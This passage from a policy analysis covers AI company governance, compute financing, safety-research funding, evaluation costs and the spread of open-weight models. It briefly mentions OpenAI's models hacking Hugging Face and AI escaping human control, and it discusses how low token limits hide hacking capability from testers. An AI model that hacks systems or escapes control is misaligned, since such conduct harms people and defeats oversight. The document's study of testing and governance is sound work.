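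The arrangement does that well. Its protection against the founders is weaker, and so is the Trust's position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that, in early October, one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. While it was empty, the Trust had a majority of the seats but had chosen only three directors, the same number as shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties.

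Anthropic also gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The current trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

Other people can also overrule the Trust. In the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rose over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz concludes that under the new charter, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees agree. For this kind of vote, employees get their own class of stock, which has no financial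 value and disappears if they join a rival.

Requiring the employees' agreement is better than leaving the decision to the founders alone, since many people join Anthropic because of its mission. But most of them also own ordinary shares, and a long pause could cost them a lot of money. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees forced the board to back down. The check is most likely to fail if the directors appointed by the trustees want to stop something that the founders and staff all want to continue.

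The founders' share goes away once fewer than three founders have been in the founders' company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public shareholders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect four. A deadlock among the founders has a similar effect, because the share's votes follow the public's when the founders have no majority. If the founders fell out, an investor campaign could therefore win general shareholder votes, but it still couldn't take control of the board.

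Anthropic openly told investors that it won't slow its development on its own, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of the industry to join any slowdown. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up AI research. A week later, Anthropic warned in an amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The research that investors are paying for therefore also brings the policy's most demanding recommendations into force.

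The law doesn't force Anthropic to resolve this in the investors' favour. Directors of a public benefit corporation can decide that a delay serves its purpose, and no outside shareholder has the votes to remove them for it. Pressure to avoid a delay is more likely to come from the company's need to pay its bills.

### Why long computing contracts cut both ways

Anthropic's computing commitments total $895.4 billion according to its amended filing, and roughly $900 billion according to Zinner. Mowshowitz put them at about $800 billion, based on the October prospectus. Most of this falls due over many years, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and at that rate its revenue would take about 13 years to match the commitments.

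The payments due soon matter more for governance. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash at Anthropic before the share sale. The sale would bring that to nearly $250 billion, provided the cash count and the sale proceeds don't overlap.

In the Rise case, where computing becomes more expensive or scarcer, these contracts protect the company. A developer without them has to rent computing at short notice and pay more. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-notice rentals in the third quarter, which contributed to its swing from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. A developer with long contracts is also less likely to need emergency money from investors when they can dictate terms.

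In Collapse, the same contracts are a burden. If a developer has agreed to pay $10 billion a year for five years and the market price of the same computing falls by two-thirds, it overpays by $6.7 billion a year, and a new competitor renting at the lower price can undercut it. Falling demand does similar damage even if computing stays expensive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic owes much of the money for its computing however little its customers use, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business, equal to 15 percent of what Anthropic has to pay in the year from September.

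Fixed bills make a voluntary pause more expensive for the same reason. Anthropic warned investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A company that has to grow to pay its bills will find it hard to withhold a better model, regardless of who elects its directors.

Suppliers can add to this pressure without holding votes. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent to Broadcom with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $10 billion of notes would grow to $15.6 billion in five years at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher one. Google could also make as much as $30 billion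 of its funding depend on revenue targets. If a pause caused Anthropic to miss a target, it would lose funding just as its income fell. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

Supplier support also helps a developer by letting it raise money without selling control. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promises to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That conclusion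 is convincing while lenders are eager, but it is little help in judging the version of Rise in which nobody will lend for a year, when suppliers that have guaranteed one developer's debts may also be in trouble.

### Whether capital was the real reason

OpenAI says that each change in its history followed from the cost of computing. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, because needing capital sounds more respectable than wanting wealth or power. Musk alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders abandoned a charity's mission to enrich themselves and Microsoft. His explanation is convenient for him too, because he now owns a competitor and, according to OpenAI, had wanted to control a for-profit version of OpenAI himself.

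There are better reasons to doubt that the need for capital explains everything. Altman made an argument about competition in May 2025, writing that capped profits had made sense when one AI developer looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Ordinary shares are also easier to use for recruiting, and employees had their own reasons to want the caps removed.

OpenAI first proposed to end both the caps on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control. In 2025, after the attorneys general got involved, it kept the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still invested. Investors seem to have insisted on uncapped shares but tolerated nonprofit control, so the original proposal went further than OpenAI needed to go to raise the money.

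Anthropic's Class F share is hard to explain by a shortage of money. The founders gave themselves a permanent majority of the general vote while the company had more than $100 billion and investors were keen to buy. They were probably both defending against future pressure and using a strong position to take more power. A developer's rules can change when capital is plentiful as well as when it is scarce, and when it is plentiful, the founders have the bargaining power.

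Capital still matters in both accounts because a large fundraising round opens every rule to renegotiation at once. The designer has to decide beforehand which rules the company can trade away and who must agree.

### Safeguards in the four planning cases

| Safeguard | Trend | Rise | Collapse | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | Investors press to loosen it at each round | Probably the first thing to go | Easy to keep, since the company needs less new money | As in Trend, because total spending still grows |
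| Special voting shares | Hold | Hold, but lenders can set conditions | Hold, in a company that matters less | Hold |
| Trust that elects the board | Works if its seats are filled | Directors may have to choose between safety and solvency | Works, unless old contracts threaten the company | Works if directors can see internal research |
| Right to delay contracts | Useful insurance | Expensive to buy, and suppliers may prefer other customers | Most valuable here | Makes it cheaper to pause research |
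| Cash reserve for a pause | Has to grow with spending | Replaces a year of fundraising | Pays for computing the company no longer needs | Has to roughly triple each year |

Profit caps do worst across the four cases. A founder who wants one should let it loosen on a published schedule as the company raises more money, so that investors have less reason to demand its removal. A nonprofit stake of fixed size is less ambitious than a cap but more likely to last.

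Special voting shares are the best defense against investors, but they protect safety only if their holders want them to. A trust is therefore a better holder, provided its board majority can't lapse by accident. A simple rule would let the trust's remaining directors cast the vote of any empty trust seat. Changes to the trust should require the consent of someone who gains nothing from a higher share price. At OpenAI, the two attorneys general played this role and got a better result than the nonprofit's board had alone. But they are elected, and their successors may care less.

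PitchBook (2026) describes a computing contract between Anthropic and SpaceX that either side can end on 90 days' notice. This term helps the developer in Collapse, but in Rise it lets the supplier leave for a customer who pays more. Giving only the developer the right to postpone deliveries, or to rent its capacity to others, would work in both cases. Suppliers would charge for that right. A 3 percent charge on $70 billion of yearly payments, for example, would be $2.1 billion a year.

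A cash reserve is the most direct protection, and its size follows from

reserve = years of pause × (committed payments + other cash costs − remaining revenue)

If a pause halved Anthropic's revenue from the third-quarter pace, the company would take in $34 billion a year. It would owe the $70.7 billion of commitments and perhaps $22 billion in other costs, leaving a gap of about $59 billion for one year. With nearly $250 billion, it could cover that gap for about four years if its commitments stayed flat. They will probably rise, so two years is a safer estimate. Even with no revenue, the money would last well over a year.

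Anthropic could afford to pause today, but no rule reserves money for that. It plans to use the proceeds of the share sale for general corporate purposes, including more computing, and each new contract shortens the pause it could afford. A binding rule would require the company to hold enough money for a 12-month pause, recalculated every quarter, and would let the directors chosen by the Trust decide when to use the reserve. Before signing another long contract, executives would have to show that the reserve still covered a full year.

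## Funding safety research and model testing through booms and busts

Much of the private money for AI safety work outside the developers comes from people and foundations whose wealth is tied to AI companies. This funding has grown quickly during the boom, and a crash could shrink it just as quickly. Safety researchers and testers use the same chips and models as everybody else, so their costs change along with their income.

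### Who pays for safety work in 2026

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers. The grantmaker expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

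The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a newer source of funding. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year, a pledge Fortune (2026) covered in March. Safety will get only part of this money, which also has to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes. The "AI resilience" programme itself includes children's wellbeing and biosecurity as well as independent testing of models.

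In October, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of its shares if stockholders approved. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for November's listing, at which those shares would be worth about $75 billion. The company has set no amount aside for safety, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that its own safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that roughly half the employees take part in donation matching, and that the company gave three dollars for every dollar early hires donated.

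| Source | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 | A technology fortune, partly invested in AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in a year, for all programmes | Almost entirely OpenAI's value |
| Anthropic's fund | About $75 billion in shares, none of it reserved for safety | Entirely Anthropic's value |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | 80% of the founders' equity, plus matched staff gifts | Almost entirely Anthropic's value |
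| Governments | Starting budgets of £100 million (UK, 2023) and up to $10 million (US, 2024) for their testing institutes | Taxes and politics |
| Developers' own safety teams | Part of research budgets worth billions | Revenue and new investment |

Nobody has a precise figure for how much of this funding depends on AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and another long-standing safety donor, are both heavily exposed to AI. If so, every large private source in the table would lose money in an AI crash.

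Some of these funders might not have to cut their grants. Olson puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, so giving $1 billion a year would use less than 1 percent of it. The foundation could keep that up even if OpenAI lost most of its value. The more immediate problem would be finding buyers for the shares.

Future funding is less certain. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thinks AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. This projection covers giving to all causes, not only AI safety. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how much those companies are worth. For example, Coefficient Giving funds much of the work of Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's models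 hacked Hugging Face.

### Two crashes and their effect on grants

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million, some of it to AI safety. FTX, his exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promised grants.

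Grantees can also lose money they have already received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its earlier payments. After FTX collapsed in 2022, Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation that year.

Other funders were in a poor position to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area and raised its standard for grants. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost 64 percent of their value in 2022, so two of the main fortunes funding the field shrank in the same year for mostly unrelated reasons. The money disappeared just as the work became more urgent, with OpenAI releasing ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy.

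A comment in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests that people could have saved much of the FTX money if they had listened to the economist Philip Trammell, who argued for giving later. But the savings would have helped only if they were held outside FTX, and even then, creditors might have claimed some of them.

The decline in AI shares in autumn 2026 has been milder so far. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). No cuts to safety grants have come to light, but it's too early to conclude much from that. Funders often approve grants months before they pay them, and Anthropic listed at a record valuation during the decline, so its employees and founders may have more money to give away than they did in September.

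### Mission hedging

One response to this exposure is to sell the AI shares, and another is to keep them or buy more as a hedge. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed "mission hedging", which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a charity works on gets worse. A charity that fights smoking, for example, could buy tobacco shares so that it has more money to fight tobacco companies when they do well. It would lose that money if the companies went bankrupt, but it would no longer need it.

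In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, something then changes both the size of the problem and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends what it has. Moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes its expected success by

endowment × [Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ) + E(U) × E(rⱼ − rₖ)]

Here U is how much good one more dollar does, each r is an asset's return, E is the average over possible futures, and Cov (covariance) measures whether two things tend to rise together. The first term is the hedge, which is positive if asset j does better than asset k in the futures where money does the most good. The second term is the ordinary comparison of expected returns.

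The hedge therefore works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. Roth Tran's example is an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit, so the same campaign helps more people when there are more smokers. Suppose each $1 million persuades 0.1 percent of them, and two futures are equally likely:

| | 10 million smokers | 20 million smokers | Average |
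|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portfolio | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| People who quit | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Tobacco-heavy portfolio | $50 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| People who quit | 500,000 | 3 million | 1.75 million |

Both portfolios have the same average value, but the hedged one helps 17 percent more people. If the campaign had steeply diminishing returns, the advantage would shrink or disappear.

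Roth Tran also lists drawbacks to owning the objectionable asset. It may have lower returns or more exposure to the whole market, donors may object, and the foundation's managers may hate owning it. Buying the shares could also help the company, but she thinks this effect is usually small. In one model she cites, investors who avoid polluters would have to hold at least 20 percent of all the money invested in a polluting firm before it cleaned up.

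That last reassurance doesn't carry over well to AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints its directors, so the foundation's decisions can change what the company does. The foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow.

Anthropic's new fund resembles a mission hedge, whether or not the company intended one. The board can add 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rises by half and the board adds the shares, the fund would more than double, from 5 percent of the baseline value to 10.5 percent (7 percent of 1.5 times the baseline).

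### The case against hedging with AI shares

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay based on data up to 2022, argues that AI shares are a bad hedge because they follow AI progress too loosely. Across 66 industries between 1973 and 2013, it reports an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share returns, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.04 after removing market-wide movements. Semiconductor shares tracked progress on AI benchmarks barely better than the S&P 500 did, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.15. Under most assumptions, a diversified portfolio with some borrowed money did more good.

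These correlations are probably too low for 2026. The essay points out that AI was a small part of what companies like Google did, whereas an investor can now buy shares in Anthropic, which does little else. But those shares have traded for only about two weeks, which is too short to measure how well they track AI progress.

The essay's second argument has held up better. Faster AI progress could make money less useful, since there may be too little time left for new research to make a difference. Investments also have less time to grow if transformative AI arrives early. When the author added this to the model, no plausible set of inputs favoured hedging.

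Many of these donors have ties to the effective altruism movement. A question on its forum, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, raises a different problem. Safety work may need money most in the futures where AI goes badly, and AI shares might crash in exactly those futures. The usual reply is that a crash most likely means AI has turned out less powerful than expected, so there's less to worry about. One of the people Chen consulted similarly suggested that safety funding would be worth much less in that situation.

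Both can be right, depending on why the shares fall. If AI stops improving, the funder loses money it no longer needs so badly, so the hedge works as intended. In Collapse, or in a bust that leaves chips cheap to rent, developers' shares could fall while dangerous abilities spread and testers have more models to examine. A serious accident could also lower share prices and make safety work more urgent at the same time. AI shares are therefore a reasonable hedge against fast progress at a few rich companies, as in Trend or Shift, but a poor hedge against AI becoming cheap.

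Safety funders already hold a lot of AI stock, and they should sell at least enough to cover the grants they have promised. An outside testing body has another reason to avoid AI shares, since it shouldn't profit when it gives a developer a good result.

### What a crash does to a fund and its grantees

Suppose a fund has $1 billion, with 80 percent in AI shares and the rest in cash, and gives away $200 million a year. If the shares halve, the fund loses 40 percent and has $600 million left. If they fall by 80 percent, it has $360 million left. Chen asked roughly five people how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of them relayed Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

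If the fund has promised $400 million in grants over the next two years, it can no longer pay them in full. It could have avoided this by moving another $200 million into cash when it made the promises. The same 80 percent fall would then have left it with $520 million, enough to pay every promised grant and have $120 million left for new work.

How much a cut hurts a research group also depends on the price of computing. Take a group that spends $6 million a year on staff and $4 million on chips, and whose funder cuts its grant from $10 million to $6 million:

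| Rental price of chips | Cost of the same work | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $10 million | 40% |
| Falls from $2.95 to $1 an hour | $7.4 million | 18% |
| Rises 38%, as in the winter of 2025–26 | $11.5 million | 48% |

A crash that causes a glut of chips would make computing cheaper, so it would do less damage to research that needs a lot of computing than to policy work, where nearly all the money goes on staff.

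### Reserves, endowments, long grants and computing time

A **reserve** is cash or short-term bonds that a funder can spend when its other assets fall in value. The objection to holding one is that waiting wastes time. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan, and it thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. But it also reports that its main constraint is its own staff's time. A funder that can't spend all its money well this year loses little by setting some aside.

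**An endowment** gives an organisation income from its own investments, which protects it from a funder's change of mind as well as from a crash, but it is very expensive. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, or about $35 million a year. To provide that by spending 5 percent of an endowment each year, Redwood would need about $700 million. If AI transforms the world within five years, most of that money would still be unspent. An endowment suits a small watchdog that has to outlast its founders better than a fast-growing laboratory.

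**A multi-year grant** moves the risk from the grantee to the funder. Epoch AI's latest grant is $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and an organisation that grows that fast takes on salaries it can't easily cut, so it needs to know the money will come. The FTX grantees had also been promised money, but a long grant is only as reliable as the assets behind it. The safest version pays the money up front or puts it in a separate account.

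**Grants in computing time** protect researchers from rising prices only if they are set as an amount of computing rather than a dollar value. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's training service, to people who study the safety of open-weight models. These credits are in dollars, so they would buy less if the company raised its prices. At the late-November price, $50,000 rents an H100 for about 17,000 hours. A grant of 17,000 hours would still cover an experiment of that length if rental prices doubled, but if a glut lowered prices, the researcher would have been better off with cash.

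Credits also can't be used for salaries, and they tie researchers to one supplier, which may be able to see what they run. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* avoids some of these problems by letting applicants request cash, computing and office space separately or together. Most groups would do best with cash for staff, a guaranteed minimum of chip-hours, and the right to exchange unused hours for cash.

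### Why a small testing budget hides what a model can do

Testers usually limit costs by stopping an AI agent after a set number of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised those limits in *More compute, more capability* and found that low limits had made models look much weaker than they were.

About 8 percent of AISI's short hacking challenges took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 percent. AISI also built a longer exercise, The Last Ones, which simulates a network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. No model completed it with a limit under 30 million tokens.

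The token limit affects results on the longest tasks most. AISI estimated the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A fixed limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

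More tokens don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. This is a problem for testers, because hacking is one of the abilities they worry about most.

Ramp's business customers paid an average of $2.50 per million tokens. At that price, 30 million tokens cost $75, while twenty hours of an expert's time would cost thousands of dollars. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens to save $50 would have reported that the model couldn't do a task that nearly any criminal could afford to run.

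### What a full evaluation costs

The calculation below uses the same price to estimate roughly what the computing for a thorough test would cost. It uses the 78 hacking tasks in AISI's analysis and assumes ten attempts at each, with every attempt using its whole budget. The week-long tasks are invented, but their budget is realistic. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which a model must rebuild existing programs from scratch, used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

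| Test | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 hacking tasks, low limit | 2.5 million | $6 | $4,900 |
| 78 hacking tasks, high limit | 50 million | $125 | $98,000 |
| The Last Ones, at the minimum | 30 million | $75 | $750 |
| 20 week-long tasks | 1 billion | $2,500 | $500,000 |

With the high limit, this comes to about $600,000 per model, mostly for the longest tasks. A leading model could easily cost several times the average price, so $2 million is also plausible. These figures exclude the staff who design the tasks and read the results. Testing at several limits adds little to the cost, because one long run also shows whether the agent had succeeded by any earlier point.

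Thirty such evaluations a year would cost about $18 million at the lower price. The UK government set up AISI's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, which would cover that comfortably. Congress gave the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for 2024, which would cover just over half at most. Both bodies' budgets have changed since then.

Testing may not get cheaper even if token prices fall. AISI earlier estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows almost sixfold a year. The number of tokens a task needs rises a little more slowly than its length, or at most in proportion, so tests at the limit of what models can do would each year need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens as the year before. Their cost would stay roughly level if the price per token fell fourfold again, but would rise several-fold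 if prices for the newest models held steady.

AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones and to find the smallest budget at which a model's abilities stop improving. Until those methods work, a report on a model should state the token limit and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

### Ways to pay for tests

Every way of paying for tests gives somebody influence over the tester:

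| Source | Threat to independence | In a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | Politicians can cut the budget or change the priorities | Steadier than the rest, unless the government needs savings |
| Fees from the developer being tested | The tester wants the customer to come back | Income falls with the number of new models |
| A levy on computing | Companies lobby over the rate | Income falls with spending on computing |
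| Access or credits from developers | The developer decides what the tester sees | Companies short of chips may withdraw them |
| Donations | Donors may own shares in the company being tested | Income falls with share prices |

Government grants keep testers independent of developers, but legislatures can be slow or lose interest. SB 53, for example, includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the cluster as support for research and safety testing, but it can start operating only if the state funds it.

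**Fees** grow with the number of models, and they put the cost on the company that creates the risk. But a tester paid by the developer may be lenient to keep its business. Credit rating agencies faced this conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. A public body can reduce this danger by collecting the fee and assigning the tester itself. The committee also proposed that SB 53 require yearly outside audits, starting only in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business, but the final law left them out. Fees would work badly in Collapse, where many small developers couldn't pay $600,000 and would have a reason to stay hidden.

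**A levy** takes a small percentage of what large developers spend on computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together are spending at a rate of about $90 billion a year, so 0.1 percent would raise $90 million. That's enough for 150 evaluations at $600,000 each, or fewer evaluations and a good staff. The income would grow automatically in Shift. No single developer could punish a tester by withholding payment, although the industry could still lobby to lower the rate. If computing spending halved, the income would too, so the testing body would need a reserve to last a year or two.

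**Access from developers** can be worth more than money, because outsiders can't buy an unreleased model or a company's internal records. It's also the easiest form of support to withdraw. OpenAI chose to bring in outside investigators after the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators is also voluntary. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment. A law could require developers to give access to government-approved testers and let those testers choose the token limits.

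Donations are quick and flexible, and they already pay for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. But if Anthropic's staff become major donors to the groups that examine Anthropic, those groups will have a reason to go easy on the company even if no donor asks them to. A testing group could limit the share of its income that comes from people with a stake in any company it tests, perhaps to a fifth. Donors could also sell their shares before giving and let an independent grantmaker choose who gets the money.

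A levy on developers is the best main source of funding for routine tests, and the law should guarantee testers access to the models. Government grants should fund tests of models whose developers pay no levy, including open-weight models, which testers can download without permission. Donations are best for new kinds of test that no public body has approved yet. Developers could pay part of the levy in chip-hours, which would protect testers if computing prices rose.

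## Preparing for very cheap or very expensive frontier AI

A levy on developers raises money only if governments can find and charge them. There could be thousands of developers in the Collapse scenario, many working in secret. In the Rise scenario there may be only three, and governments may depend on them too much to discipline them. Better thresholds, charters and budgets wouldn't solve either problem, and the preparations that would help take years.

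### Training a capable model on one server

Governments can oversee AI through a few large developers because training takes a cluster that is hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. The table shows how many H100s it would take at the end of 2028 to train an equally capable model in the same time. It also shows how many months from now training such a model will cost $1 million, if costs keep falling at each case's rate.

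| Case | H100s at the end of 2028 | Months until training costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 830 | 30 |
| Rise | 3,300 | 58 |
| Collapse | 8 | 14 |
| Shift | 830 | 30 |

Eight H100s fit in one server. A regulator could perhaps track every site with 3,000 H100s, but not every office with one such server.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He considers a possible international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that makes the threshold useless. People could keep using existing models. He then lists 15 developments that could make the agreement unworkable and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse,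 including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

His agreement concentrates on training because running a model is much harder to police. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

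Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its 2026 models made this worry more immediate. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would have published algorithmic advances, assuming that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might already be big enough. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He guesses a model like Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP to train with the newest methods, which is reassuring for now. In 15 months, however, training the same model might take only about 3,000 chips running for three months.

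### How far open-weight models trail

Most people who want a capable model can download one instead of training it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January, scored 148, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of GPT-5's training computation, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

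*How far behind are open models* estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's testing body, CAISI, similarly found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

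Open models can also be much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model didn't get as far.

At present, this spread depends on a few well-funded developers, mostly Chinese, who choose to publish their models. Governments could in principle negotiate with them over what to release and when. In Collapse there would be too many developers to negotiate with, and any one of them could spread the ability by ignoring an agreement. Even now, the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

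### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can use the time before a dangerous ability spreads if they know it is coming. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why there is a delay in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better methods have an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the same budget. The developer with the most computing power therefore reaches a new ability first, and has moved on to something stronger by the time others reach it.

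Helen Toner calls the delay between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Tracking large computing clusters is a reasonable way to find frontier developers. But a policy meant to keep a fixed capability from spreading has to cover more people every year, because the computing power needed to reach that capability keeps falling.

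She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and researchers can predict a dangerous ability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biology. For defenders,

usable time = date of wide availability − date of a credible warning

A warning three months earlier is worth as much as a release three months later, and it doesn't require anyone's competitors to cooperate.

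Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

### What defenders did with five months

The best test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. Anthropic held back the general release and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave security partners early access,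 according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026).

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consider GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview similar. Less than five months separated the two models, so the 6 to 7 month lag reported by Epoch AI implies that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker. Either way, defenders had roughly five months.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the project's first weeks. Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

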